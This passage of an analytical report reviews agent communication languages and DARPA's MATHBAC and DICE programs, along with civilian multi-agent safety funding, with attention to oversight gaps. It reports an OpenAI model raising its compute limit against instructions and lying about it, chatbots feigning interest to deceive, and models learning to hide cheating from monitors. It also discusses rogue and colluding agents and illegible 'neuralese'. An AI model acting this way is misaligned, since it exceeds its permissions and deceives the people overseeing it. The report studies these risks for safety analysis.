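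Programs could pass such a message along without being able to interpret its last line. Special agents called facilitators kept track of which programs could answer which questions. *KQML as an agent communication language* (Finin, Labrou and Mayfield, 1995) reports an experiment in military transportation that linked four programs that had not been designed to work together: a planner, a scheduler, a knowledge base and a program that reasoned from past cases. Linking programs in this way was clearly useful to an armed force with many old computer systems.

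Finin and colleagues also wrote that a good agent language should be readable by people, support private exchanges and let agents verify one another's identity. KQML did well on readability, but they admitted that its developers had not properly addressed security or even decided whether the language or the underlying network should handle it. The internet's designers had left a similar gap, and the original goal may again explain it, since people who want to translate between two knowledge bases have little reason to ask whether one contains deliberate falsehoods.

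### Sincere agents

In 1995 KQML's performatives had only plain-English definitions. Labrou and Finin later wrote formal ones. In a simplified version of their definition of "tell", agent A may tell agent B a statement only if A believes it and knows that B wants to know about it. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, wrote a similar rule for its own language. An agent that "informs" another must believe the statement, must not think the other already has a view on it, and must intend the other to believe it.

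*Toolsuite* calls such definitions "mentalist" because they depend on the beliefs and intentions of the agents. Nobody else can check those beliefs and intentions. Suppose a seller's agent informs a buyer's agent that no other shop has the product for less than $50. If this is false, the seller's agent may have been mistaken or may have broken the rule, and the message looks the same in both cases. An inspector would have to find the belief inside the program, and many programs have no part that clearly stores one.

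*Toolsuite* favors an alternative that defines messages by the public commitments they create. An offer to sell at $50 commits the seller to deliver if the buyer pays in time. Anyone with the messages and the delivery records can check whether the seller kept the commitment, whatever its agent believed.

The objection applies more to the later formal rules than to the original KQML, which left such matters to programmers. It also matters much less when all the agents have the same owner, who can build them to report accurately. Agents with different principals may gain by hiding what they know, so a rule that requires sincerity assumes away much of the problem.

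The languages did not fully deliver interoperability either. Labrou and Finin found that each project wrote its own software for naming agents, registering them and handling messages, so systems often could not communicate even when they used the same language. The formal meaning of messages turned out to be developers' smallest concern. Labrou and Finin saw more promise in agreed sequences of messages, such as the steps of an auction, because these concern what agents visibly do.

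### Control of Agent-Based Systems

DARPA's next large program on the subject, Control of Agent-Based Systems (CoABS), ran from the late 1990s to about 2002, and its early goals gave safety a much larger place. Its manager, James Hendler, wrote in a June 2000 slide deck, *Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS) & DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML)*, that the goal was to "safely control, coordinate and manage" large systems of autonomous agents. He gave two example problems. Agents from different developers could not cooperate, and there was no adequate way to stop a large, varied set of agents from behaving dangerously or chaotically on a network. Such agents might clog the network, waste resources, shut systems down or open security holes.

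This is close to what researchers now call multi-agent safety. It includes failures that can happen without an attacker, and Hendler proposed studying competition between agents as well as cooperation.

Two years later, Dylan Schmorrow, by then the manager, described the program differently. In Schmorrow (2002), *The DARPA Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS) Program*, the goal was a comprehensive and scalable approach to "software agent interoperability". The first of the program's three tasks was an "agent grid", software that let old military systems connect to agents without a redesign. The second was a set of interoperability standards. The third was to scale up methods of controlling agents, from small teams to thousands, and it still included guaranteed behavior on unreliable networks.

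Safety therefore remained in the program, but as one of its tasks rather than its goal. Slides and a short paper by two different managers are thin evidence for why this happened, but the schedule suggests a plausible reason. Schmorrow planned to spend the final year demonstrating the technology and handing it over to the Army, Navy and Air Force. A poster from the same year, *Control of Agent Based Systems Key Transitions*, calls a Navy laboratory experiment "highly successful" and says that it focused on interoperability and scalability. It is much easier to show a visitor two old systems exchanging data for the first time than to show that a thousand agents will not behave chaotically next year.

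CoABS also produced an unusual military case in which agents served different principals. Sixteen partners joined its Coalition Agents Experiment, which grouped agents into domains along national and organizational lines and controlled access between them. The partners were allies who had already agreed to cooperate, so the main difficulty was deciding what to share rather than reaching a bargain.

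### MATHBAC

In April 2026 DARPA's Defense Sciences Office returned to the subject with a program on the mathematics of communication between agents. The solicitation, *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026), cites the internet protocols as a precedent. Developers can already connect agents with protocols such as Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol, but DARPA complains that developers choose which agents communicate, and about what, by trial and error.

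The solicitation suggests treating each agent as a mathematical operator, something that takes an input, changes its internal state and produces an output. Engineers have long studied machines this way. If they know how each operator behaves, they can sometimes predict how a combination of operators will behave without running it.

One of DARPA's analogies is preconditioning, in which a cheap, rough calculation speeds up an accurate one. Suppose you want to solve 10*x* = 50 by repeated correction. You guess *x*, calculate the shortfall 50 − 10*x*, divide it by a rough estimate of the number 10, and add the result to your guess. Each round multiplies the remaining error by

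1 − 10 / estimate

With an estimate of 8, this factor is −0.25, and five rounds reduce the error about a thousandfold. An overcautious estimate of 100 gives a factor of 0.9, and the same reduction takes 66 rounds. You can therefore use the factor to predict how fast the method will work before you run it. DARPA hopes for similar predictions about systems such as a small, fast model that prepares work for a large, slow one.

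Language models are far less regular than this equation, so the solicitation calls for local approximations around particular kinds of input. These could be quite useful for predicting ordinary performance, but would probably be less reliable for rare, strange inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

The first phase lasts 16 months and has two technical areas. Teams in the first area design protocols, including how many agents a task needs and which of them communicate at each stage. Teams in the second extract general principles from data. They must first rediscover a known scientific law using agents trained only on literature from before its discovery, and then find at least one new law or correlation. DARPA's example of a very ambitious result is a periodic table for molecules.

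DARPA (2026) told applicants that teams may use different agents during this phase, but that an agent must not change during or after a "campaign", which is one attempt to solve a scientific problem.

The agents start to change in the second phase, which is due to last 18 months. They might rewrite their own code, retrain themselves, update their shared memory, split into specialists or create new agents. Teams would steer these changes by rewarding performance, such as finishing sooner, exchanging fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process) or using less energy. The result would be roughly the kind of self-directed research system that AI Forge's second list of challenges is meant to help control.

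Each first-phase award can be worth at most $2 million, and DARPA expects to make more than one. The Defense Post's *DARPA's $2M Bet* mistakenly presents this limit as the program's funding for the phase. DARPA planned to start work on 15 September 2026, which would put the second phase between January 2028 and July 2029. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards.

The solicitation lists a shared mailbox instead of a program manager's name, so it is hard to tell how far the agenda follows one person's earlier research. The choice of mathematics still helps explain the agenda. The solicitation's main analogies, including preconditioning, come from numerical analysis, where every part of a calculation contributes to the same result. Game theory, which studies agents with different aims, would have led to different questions.

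### What the evaluators will score

An independent team will evaluate the work. The solicitation sets the minimum that its scoring must cover:

| Technical area | What the evaluators score |
|---|---|
| Communication protocols | improvement in the success rate; faster completion; transfer to related tasks |
| Principles from data | number of data streams; amount and richness of the data; time needed to separate common factors from particular ones; interpretability to a human expert |

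DARPA has tried to avoid some weaknesses of numerical targets. The evaluators will compare teams with the best research system available at the time, so a team must keep improving after it beats an older one. They will also write separate test problems for each team. Teams must explain mathematically why their method worked or failed, and DARPA told applicants that better performance without a new theory would not qualify.

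The requirement to explain failures could help safety research, because a theory of why groups of agents fail would help people prevent those failures. The solicitation also calls for mathematical models of a group's stability, and teams must record the agents' messages and internal states and share them with the evaluators. Interpretability is the scored criterion closest to a safety property, but it applies to the scientific principles that the agents discover. The solicitation describes interpretable design principles for the protocols as "highly desirable" but does not include them in the minimum score.

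The minimum criteria don't cover whether agents report honestly, whether one agent's false claim spreads through the group, whether the group can withstand a compromised member, or whether a person can stop the group. Suppose a team removes from its protocol an agent that checks the others' work. Out of 100 campaigns, successes rise from 60 to 66 and the average time falls from ten hours to six, but confident, false results rise from 5 to 15. The protocol would score better on success and speed, even though the group had become three times as likely to mislead its users. The evaluators may add a criterion that catches this, but they are not required to.

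### Why only science

DARPA's stated ambitions for MATHBAC extend to military strategy, but the solicitation restricts the research to scientific subjects to make it "tractable". DARPA gives four reasons for choosing science: it has a large body of organized knowledge, its discoveries often combine several fields, those discoveries require reasoning by analogy, and it offers a clear way to check results and measure success.

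This is unusually direct evidence that a program's tests influence which problems it studies. An experiment can show whether a predicted chemical reaction occurs, but it is much harder to determine whether two companies' agents reached a fair agreement, or whether a logistics network would have been more stable under another protocol. A civilian funder might well make the same choice for the same reason, so the military mission does not explain it.

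The restriction to science also excludes some safety problems from study, though no one decided to exclude them. Agents looking for a chemical law for one team share a goal, so they have nothing to bargain over, although they can still misunderstand each other or repeat each other's mistakes. A protocol that works well for such agents may do badly between a buyer and a seller, as the sincerity rules did.

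### A language people may not be able to read

The solicitation also discusses the language that agents use. In the first phase, they exchange ordinary language and numbers. For the second, DARPA suggests that better coordination might involve "a completely new domain language", which it compares to chemists' diagrams and architects' blueprints. It cites cases of new languages emerging in AI systems, which it calls "beautiful", and says they point towards the "Neuralese" of AI 2027. The program's web page, *MATHBAC*, lists the use of human language among the practices that can make today's agents inefficient.

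*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a scenario about how advanced AI might escape human control. Its AI systems reason in neuralese, long lists of numbers taken from inside a model, which carry far more information than words. Neuralese makes the systems more capable, but their developers can no longer read their reasoning. In the less disastrous ending, the developers go back to models that reason in English. DARPA mentions neuralese as a promising prospect but omits its role in the scenario.

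One of the "beautiful" cases involves Facebook chatbots from 2017, which DARPA describes as working to share a treasure equitably. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which two chatbots divided books, hats and balls. Each had its own hidden values for the items and tried to maximize its own score. The researchers kept one chatbot fixed during training because training both at once made them drift away from English. Some chatbots also learned to feign interest in a worthless item so they could concede it later. The case involved conflicting goals and deception, neither of which MATHBAC's minimum criteria cover.

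The efficiency argument is serious. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu, Min and colleagues let language models pass their internal working memory directly to each other. The models answered more accurately than when they exchanged text, and about twice as fast. A program that rewards speed and short messages will probably push agents toward this kind of exchange, whether or not anyone intends it.

Safety researchers worry that overseers could lose the ability to read AI systems' reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a second model caught much more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's written reasoning as well as its actions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several leading AI companies and research institutes warned that this kind of oversight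 is fragile and could end if systems reason in internal numbers rather than text. Both papers are mainly about a single model's reasoning. The concern seems at least as strong for messages between agents, because anyone investigating how a group of agents went wrong will start with what they sent each other.

Readable messages do not guarantee safety. Baker and colleagues also found that when they penalized a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Agents could likewise hide a signal in ordinary English. A new notation could also be unfamiliar but learnable, like chemical diagrams, and some of MATHBAC's planned tools might help people follow it. One, the "Principle Speaker", is supposed to translate patterns inside a model into terms people can understand.

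In the solicitation, DARPA also asks for an "oracle" that confirms whether the receiving agent understood a message. For oversight, you would also want to know whether a person could understand the message. One test would be to give outside chemists a log of the agents' messages and ask them to predict what the agents did next. DARPA's Explainable AI program ran studies of this general kind, but DARPA told MATHBAC applicants that research on human subjects is out of scope.

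## The DICE program for large groups of AI agents

Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) is DARPA's other new program on interacting agents. Its agents take part in simulated military operations, while MATHBAC's work together on scientific problems. The program's premise is that some agents will break down, fall under an enemy's control or turn against the mission on their own.

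The program manager, Susmit Jha, joined DARPA in August 2025, and the solicitation appeared ten months later. According to his DARPA staff profile, he had led research on trustworthy and interpretable AI at SRI, which tried to verify secure operating systems in the 1970s. His own research covers AI systems that people can steer and groups of agents that they can control. Like Licklider's, the program is very close to what its manager was already working on.

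### Removing the coordinator

Most groups of AI agents have a coordinator, which is a fixed script or another agent that hands out tasks and combines the results. In the DICE solicitation, DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office gives several reasons why this would work badly in a war. An enemy could defeat the whole group by disabling or subverting the coordinator. The coordinator also has to receive news of any change and send back new orders over radio links that may be jammed. If the coordinator is a language model, it can take in only a limited amount of information at once, so a large group will overwhelm it. DARPA accepts that a coordinator may be good enough for predictable office work.

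The Debrief's *DARPA Wants to Build an Army of 100,000 AI Agents* points to another motive, which is that an enemy can learn to predict a scripted system. DARPA therefore wants agents that devise their own plans but stay within the commander's intent, hence the term "controlled emergence".

DICE teams won't build the agents, which may come from several vendors and run on different models. They will build an adaptor, a piece of software attached to each agent that handles its dealings with its neighbors and keeps it to its role. The program has three technical areas:

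- Coordination: how agents divide up a mission, combine conflicting reports and carry on when some members fail or lie.
- Control of the single agent: how the adaptor keeps an agent to its role and the mission over thousands of reasoning steps.
- Testing: the simulated world, the agents in it, the scenarios and the scoring.

Each research team must work on both coordination and control, because the two depend on each other. A plan that needs an agent to stay in role for 2,000 steps is useless if the adaptor can only keep it in role for 500. The organization that runs the tests cannot join a research team, so it will not evaluate its own work.

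### An auction without an auctioneer

DARPA uses an auction to illustrate how the agents could coordinate. Suppose a commander wants water delivered to villages cut off by an earthquake. The request reaches a few agents, which pass it on to their neighbors. An agent that reads satellite images offers to find the open roads and broadcasts the rest of the mission. A truck agent offers to deliver water along those roads. An agent that repairs radios has nothing to contribute and forwards the message. Offers can include a cost, and the agents choose between competing plans by an agreed rule, such as the lowest total cost. If the truck breaks down, the agents auction the delivery again without redoing the rest of the plan.

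Reid Smith described a similar scheme in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). A computer with a task to hand out, called the manager, announces the task, which computers can bid and when bidding closes. Other computers send bids, and the manager awards a contract to the best one. The winner can split the task and announce the pieces, so it may be a contractor for one computer and a manager for several others. Each contract has a manager, but nobody runs the whole network. In DARPA's version, the bidder decides how to split the work.

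Smith's main example was a sensor network that tracks vehicles moving through an area. DARPA was funding such networks at the time through its Distributed Sensor Networks program, part of the original Information Processing Techniques Office, where Robert Kahn wanted to know whether the ARPANET's methods would work for large numbers of cheap sensors. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used microphone arrays to track low-flying aircraft. At the University of Massachusetts, Daniel Corkill and Victor Lesser, one of the designers of Hearsay-II, built a simulated network whose nodes tracked vehicles by exchanging partial estimates and using them to correct errors.

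Sensors in these systems could be noisy and messages could get lost, but all the computers shared the goal of producing an accurate map. Their bids were honest estimates because no computer could gain from a false one. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth called this the "benevolent agent" assumption in 1985 and studied what happens without it. In 1993 Tuomas Sandholm adapted Contract Net for separate delivery companies, each bidding based on what an extra job would cost it.

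DICE drops part of the assumption by allowing for compromised agents. Suppose an honest truck can deliver the water in four hours, but a compromised truck bids one hour, wins and never leaves. Under the original protocol, the manager could announce the task again, but the same truck might win again. DARPA therefore wants a reputation system in which neighbors track which agents have failed them and isolate repeat offenders. Several compromised trucks could exploit this system to damage an honest truck's reputation. Teams will have to address this too, since the solicitation mentions collusion among compromised agents.

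DICE still assumes that all the agents on a side have one rightful commander, so an agent with different aims is a fault to isolate. In Sandholm's setting, that agent would be another company, whose interests a good agreement has to respect. Some of DICE's research could still be useful there, because DARPA lists mechanism design among the possible methods. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory concerned with finding rules under which self-interested participants do best by being honest.

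### Keeping an agent in its role

Language models tend to lose track of their instructions over long tasks. One remedy that DARPA suggests is activation steering. A researcher puts the same question to a model with and without an instruction to play a role, say a supply officer, and records the numbers inside the network (its activations) both times. Then

role vector = activations with the role − activations without it

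While the agent works, the adaptor adds a multiple of this vector to the agent's activations, which pushes the agent back towards its role. The agent drifts if the multiple is too small, but too large a multiple may make it too rigid to think of a new plan when the situation changes.

Steering requires access to the model's internals, which companies selling closed models don't provide. For closed models, the adaptor can edit the agent's memory, limit its tools or set up incentives. DARPA suggests that more capable models should respond better to incentives, and that the awareness that makes people fear rogue agents could help control them. This is plausible for an agent that wants what the incentives offer, but an agent that understands the incentives might also learn to look well behaved.

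The solicitation proposes a way to measure how well an agent holds together. It splits the agent's error into a systematic part, the square of the bias, and an erratic part, the variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose one supply agent is confused. Its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 9, so its total error is 10 and its incoherence is 90%. Another agent consistently hoards fuel. Its squared bias is 90 and its variance is 10, so its total error is 100 but its incoherence is only 10%. The hoarder scores much better on incoherence, even though its total error is ten times as large.

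A rogue agent with a stable goal of its own would probably look like the hoarder. DARPA wants teams to measure alignment with the mission separately, which should catch such an agent, and suggests comparing an agent's activations directly with its role vector. But a team that tried to improve only the ratio could end up with agents that are consistently wrong.

### A manager who expects rogue agents

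Jha is unusually blunt about the danger for an official who runs a military program. One of his slides for a 2026 conference is headed "AI agents going 'rogue' is 'expected'". His reasoning is familiar from AI safety research. Training rewards systems for finding shortcuts. Staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping anyone from changing its final goal will usually help an agent achieve that goal, whatever it is. Models also learn from text in which people scheme. In one of his examples, an OpenAI model had a limit of 100 computing credits and instructions not to change it. The model raised the limit to 500 and later lied about it.

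Jha's remedy is to have agents keep one another in check. According to the slides, "Trust comes from a collective of controlled agents", and the choice between capability and control is "a false dichotomy". In the keynote talk *The Cognitive Shift*, Jha asks how agents can organize themselves while remaining "strictly under human control".

The evidence for this remedy is still limited. Jha acknowledges in the slides that experiments with decentralized coordination have used fewer than 50 agents on simple tasks. One result Jha cites as grounds for confidence comes from the shared-lake benchmark, where even the best language models often let the resource collapse.

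In May 2026 Jha presented a different set of slides, from the Information Processing Techniques Office, to possible applicants. The slides present Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a warning. Over three days, a measure of the agents' behavior fell from 0.526 to 0.488, and some agents revealed their users' passwords for online services. DARPA infers that an isolated group of agents will go astray without outside control. But the same slide cites an analysis that classed only 15% of the active agents as autonomous and 55% as influenced by people, so Moltbook is weak evidence of how agents behave when left to themselves.

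Mutual checking, like the Byzantine protocols, works less well among agents that share a model. Agents with the same bad habit might even vouch for one another. Requiring models from different vendors makes this less likely, though DARPA mostly justifies the requirement on grounds other than safety.

### Three phases

The program is due to last 36 months. The targets below come from the solicitation and the May slides. DARPA calls them "notional" because the testing team will refine them.

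| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | working without a coordinator | resisting attack | scale |
| Length | 9 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages in a mission | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Share of agents that fail or are compromised | 20%, simple failures | 20%, Byzantine failures | 33% |
| Messages needed to recover, with *n* agents | order *n*² | order *n* log *n* | order *n* |
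| Reasoning steps an agent stays in role | 1,000, no attack | 1,000, under attack | 10,000, under attack |
| Opponent in the tests | a group with a coordinator | other teams | other teams |

In the first phase, the research teams have to beat the best available system that has a coordinator. They then compete against each other in playoffs. The playoff in month 23 decides which teams go on to the last phase, and DARPA expects to keep more than one.

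Applicants had to assume a February 2027 start in their budgets. On that schedule, the comparison with a coordinated group would take place in September 2027, the down-select in December 2028 and the last playoff in December 2029. The call closed on 25 August 2026, according to the Information Processing Techniques Office's listing, which gives no budget or number of awards. DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners.

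The first-phase tests will show whether a group without a coordinator performs better than a group with one, but they are less likely to show whether it is easier or harder to oversee. Removing the coordinator eliminates both a single point that an enemy could capture and the obvious place for a person to watch the group. Comparing the two designs would be a good opportunity to measure both effects, although none of DARPA's listed measures covers oversight.

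### How much checking the targets allow

The target in the recovery row limits how closely agents can watch one another. DARPA counts the messages that a group needs to return to its earlier rate of success after some members fail. When the group doubles in size, a target of order *n*² lets the number of messages quadruple, while a target of order *n* only lets it double.

If each of 100,000 agents checked every other agent, the number of exchanges would be

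100,000 × 99,999 / 2 ≈ 5 billion

If each agent checked only *k* neighbors, the total would be 100,000 × *k* checks, or 1 million for ten neighbors. The final target therefore permits local checks but rules out having every agent check every other.

Agents send very few messages during a mission. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* explains that the rising message counts in the table cover a whole mission, while the shrinking orders of growth apply to recovery. In every phase, the mission total is ten times the number of agents, so each agent sends ten messages on average. If each agent checked on ten neighbors once, that would equal all the traffic planned for the mission. These figures are targets for size rather than upper limits, so a team could send more, but that would go against the program's general push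 for sparse communication.

Local checks can also give the wrong answer. Suppose 33% of agents are compromised and ten randomly chosen neighbors vote on whether an agent is honest. Compromised agents will hold at least six of the ten votes in about 7% of cases, producing some 7,300 unreliable verdicts across the group. With 50 voters, that share falls below 1%, but a round of checks then takes 5 million messages. An attacker who could choose which agents to take over would do better than chance by picking agents that neighbor each other.

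The figure of 33% is just below a theoretical limit. Under the classic result on Byzantine failures, 100,000 agents can reach agreement without signed messages if at most 33,333 of them are faulty. However, Danny Dolev and Rüdiger Reischuk proved in 1985 that the number of messages a deterministic protocol needs grows with the square of the number of faulty agents it can tolerate. Tolerating 33,000 faulty agents would take hundreds of millions of messages.

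So no team can meet the last recovery target and also guarantee that all honest agents agree. A team could let a small, randomly chosen committee decide and accept a slight risk that compromised agents dominate it. Or it could have agents act safely without full agreement, which the solicitation allows. DARPA told applicants that it expects statistical guarantees rather than strict determinism, so this seems deliberate. The important question for safety is how bad the outcome is in the few cases where the guarantee fails, which average recovery time doesn't measure.

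### What the tests can reveal

The testing team will create failed, compromised and rogue agents by instructing some agents to behave that way. This is easy to do, and it means the evaluators know for certain which agents are misbehaving. Collusion and deception are hard to score without that knowledge. The evaluators could count how many misbehaving agents the group isolates, how long that takes and how many honest agents it expels.

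These tests can't show how often agents turn rogue without being told to, or what the early signs are. An agent told to hoard fuel starts at a set moment and behaves as the testers intended. An agent that has gradually come to protect its reserves might do most of its job well and give a sensible reason for each refusal, so a detector that works on the first agent could easily miss it.

DARPA similarly limits the attacks. An attacker can make an agent abandon its role only by manipulating its context, meaning the messages, observations and other information it receives. DARPA told applicants that the focus is on the models and what they are told rather than on the underlying network. No one will tamper with a model's training to plant a hidden trigger, although the testers could imitate the result by giving an agent secret instructions. An agent also passes if it spots a suspicious message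 and refuses to act on it. This rule could make a group useless if all its agents became too suspicious, but the mission's success rate should reveal the problem.

DICE teams face deception mostly in the second phase, after nine months in which failures are mostly non-malicious. The internet's designers also got their network working among trusted users first, and found it hard to secure afterwards. DICE teams at least know from the start that they will face attacks and that the down-select depends on withstanding them.

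Some of DARPA's requirements go beyond staged attacks. The testing team must devise scenarios that bring out collaboration, competition and collusion. The solicitation compares this to using a traffic simulator to find the conditions that cause a jam, except that these agents can reason. A good scenario could produce collusion that nobody scripted. Other scenarios must give agents scattered and contradictory evidence, to test whether they combine it or just reinforce what they all already believed. These could reveal failures that involve no attacker, as when the nine identical agents all chose the same service.

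The solicitation also requires research teams to explain whether their defenses work regardless of why agents fail, including when agents go rogue "on their own". This is broader than AI Forge's multi-agent challenge, which is about subversion by an adversary. In the last phase, agents will be able to create other agents, so a method that relies on knowing every agent from the start will probably fail.

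DARPA expects the testing team to release its simulation and scenarios to the public. These may be the most valuable part of DICE for outside researchers, who could run the same 5,000 agents without an enemy, give them different commanders or add a measure that the program left out.

How fast a person can stop the group is an obvious thing to measure. None of the listed targets covers it, though the testing team is free to propose one that does. DARPA wants the agents to remain under human control, but also to carry out a mission without continuous human involvement once a person assigns it. An order to stop would have to spread from neighbor to neighbor. If each agent that received it told two others that had not yet heard, it could reach 100,000 agents in about 16 rounds. But a third of the agents might refuse to pass it on, and honest agents trained to distrust unexpected messages might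 take it for an enemy trick. Designers who make the group better at ignoring false orders therefore have to take more care that it still obeys real ones.

That freedom makes the choice of testing team very important. The team will pick the scenarios, turn the general targets into scores, decide what a rogue agent does and choose the models. DARPA told applicants to expect that many of the closed models won't be the latest releases, because it wants variety. A defense that works against an older model's clumsy deception might not work against the models in use by 2029.

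### Playing to win

In the playoffs, groups of agents with different commanders finally meet. Whether they learn anything except how to fight depends on the scoring.

Suppose two teams want a mine worth 10 points. If they share it, each gets 5. If they fight, each spends 4 points and has an even chance of taking the mine, so each averages 1. But if the judges only record which team finished ahead, sharing produces a tie, while fighting gives each team an even chance of winning. A team that expects to fight slightly better than its opponent should then always fight, even though both teams end up with fewer points on average.

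An applicant asked DARPA whether one team's gain would be the other's loss, and DARPA referred the applicant to the solicitation. In it, DARPA asks the testing team to describe the "conflicting and orthogonal goals" of the two sides. Orthogonal goals don't affect each other, so both sides could succeed. If the testing team also scored each group on its own results, the playoffs could become a rare large test of bargaining between agents with different principals. But a ranking by wins seems more likely, because DARPA needs to decide which teams to drop.

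The solicitation's sample scenario includes some negotiation and covers a whole war effort, from mining raw materials in disputed areas to manufacturing, supply, battle and damage assessment. An agent in charge of a mine might negotiate for materials or ask other agents to help defend the mine. A drone might consist of separate agents for navigation, perception and communication, and the group could turn a surveillance drone into a radio relay. As described, though, most of the bargaining is between agents in one side's supply chain that share a commander.

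As in its robot contests, DARPA won't let the research teams see the final scenarios in advance. The testing team will settle them in month 34, a month before the last playoff. This makes it harder to build agents for one particular set of scenarios. Teams still have an incentive to focus on what the playoffs test, because a team that spends its time on a property they don't test could be out of the program by month 23.

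### Who can take part and what they can publish

Companies and universities can apply, but government laboratories and research centers with close federal ties cannot. Organizations outside the United States may take part if they comply with export controls and security rules. AI Forge requires principal investigators to be citizens or permanent residents, but the DICE solicitation does not. Applicants who want a cooperative agreement or one of DARPA's more flexible contracts must undergo a security review, for which they list their key people's backgrounds and other sources of support. Every winner must meet a basic cybersecurity standard, and the testing team must meet a higher one.

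These conditions favor organizations that already work with the government. A small AI safety group might have good ideas for the tests but no computer system approved for controlled information. It could still join a larger team as a subcontractor, or wait for the public version of the platform.

Under National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in 1985, the US government restricts the results of fundamental research as little as possible. Fundamental research is work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. DARPA expects DICE teams to publish most of their papers and code and to produce lecture notes, but it does not treat the whole program as fundamental research. Some awards will require teams to get permission before they publish, because the results might reveal how well a military system performs.

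Much of the work may also fall under rules for "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but cannot be freely shared. DARPA's *Controlled Unclassified Information Guide* (2026) covers test results from applying the program's methods to military platforms or data, AI models trained on military data, and simulations of military scenarios. By default, only US government agencies and their contractors may receive this material. The guide also requires teams to submit anything they want to make public to DARPA's release review.

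In the solicitation, DARPA asks for a public test platform where every scenario is relevant to the military. This is in some tension with the guide, which restricts simulations of military scenarios. The likely solution is a public version with abstract units and invented geography. According to the solicitation, only some scenarios in the third phase will be controlled, and DARPA plans a public leaderboard in month 30.

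Military interest in the results could tighten the restrictions as the program goes on. DARPA's program page, *DICE*, rules out developing or deploying autonomous systems in the real world. But Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026) reports that DICE may supply ideas to the Pentagon's lead office for drone warfare, whose budget would rise from $226 million to $54 billion under the 2027 proposal. An office with that budget would want to know how groups of agents fail and would have good reason to keep the findings secret.

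The restrictions could therefore fall on the results safety researchers most want to see. Methods and early tests with 500 or 5,000 agents will probably be public, but some failures may appear only with 100,000 agents under attack, in the phase where DARPA has reserved the right to keep scenarios closed. Outside researchers could try to reproduce those failures on the public platform, but they would have to pay for the computing to run 100,000 agents.

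## Which multi-agent safety problems defense and civilian funders cover

In June 2026, the month DARPA issued the DICE solicitation, five civilian funders announced a joint call for research on multi-agent safety. They are the AI company Google DeepMind, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google's charitable arm Google.org, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

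### A call about many principals

According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the funders will spend up to $10 million on researchers anywhere in the world. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists awards of up to $300,000 for exploratory work and up to $1 million for larger projects, each lasting one or two years. The full $10 million would pay for ten of the largest projects or about 33 of the largest exploratory ones. By comparison, a single award in MATHBAC's 16-month first phase can reach $2 million. Only universities and nonprofits can lead projects, but companies can join as partners. The funders planned to choose winners in autumn 2026 but do not appear to have announced any.

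The call has four priority areas:

- Sandboxes and testbeds: realistic, repeatable simulations of agents that interact over long periods.
- The science of agent networks: how a population's behavior depends on its members and on who is connected to whom.
- Agent infrastructure: stress tests of the systems agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments.
- Oversight and control: ways to detect collusion, trace a failure to the agents that caused it, and step in.

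The funders' exclusions show an even larger difference from DARPA's programs. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners will not fund solutions that need one "privileged overseer or principal" to govern all the agents. Much of DICE relies on one, because every agent on a side has the same commander. The funders also exclude work that mainly improves agents' performance, even if it includes safety analysis, which would probably rule out most of MATHBAC. AI Forge's challenges on single systems would be ineligible too, because the funders leave the safety of individual agents to others.

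The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* also lists "toy systems", such as repeated games with a few fixed moves, unless the researchers have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents with tools and memory. This should keep out a lot of work that would never apply to real agents, but it also excludes some cheap theoretical research and favors groups that can afford to run the most capable models.

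### Scaling Trust

ARIA gives its program directors much of the freedom that DARPA's managers have, but it reports to Britain's business department and has no military mission. Comparing its programs with DARPA's can therefore help separate the effects of ARPA-style management from those of a military mission.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million. ARIA assumes that AI agents will soon bargain on behalf of people who do not trust one another and may use different platforms. For example, a delivery van's agent might pay residents' agents for permission to drive past their homes. ARIA is funding open-source tools and theory for these negotiations, as well as a public competition called the Arena.

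ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes a plan for the Arena, in which each agent receives a task and a set of security policies and gets separate scores for completing the task and obeying the policies. An agent that refused every deal would leak nothing but would fail its task. Some teams can enter as attackers, whose only aim is to make other agents break their policies.

One sample challenge asks agents to find the items their private lists share. Suppose two clinics each have 1,000 patients and share 40 of them. Their agents could find the 40 by exchanging full lists, but each clinic would learn 960 names it had no right to know, and the agents would lose points. The best strategy is a known cryptographic method that reveals only the overlap, and the agents have to work out on their own that they need it.

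These scores could miss collusion, or even reward it. If two sellers' agents agree to charge £15 for something that would otherwise cost £10, both sellers earn more and neither leaks any data, but the buyer pays £5 extra. ARIA warns that agents might "collude and cartelise against humans" if they learn cryptography, but its main scores do not cover collusion.

ARIA now expects to open the Arena in early 2027, not in the third quarter of 2026 as originally planned, so the Arena has no results yet. ARIA's *Funded projects* page for the program lists the first teams, including one at the Institute for Decentralized AI that automates the design of rules for agents' interactions and one at Cambridge that embeds watermarks in robots' movements.

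In the first version of the program's plan, from November 2025, game theory for AI agents was a core part of the research. In February 2026, ARIA dropped it as a core subject and added research on agents that design their own security protocols. ARIA gave no reason for the change and still calls game theory "a fascinating topic". Negotiation is still among the tools it will fund, but the theoretical research has moved towards protocols that someone can attack or prove secure.

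### Safeguarded AI

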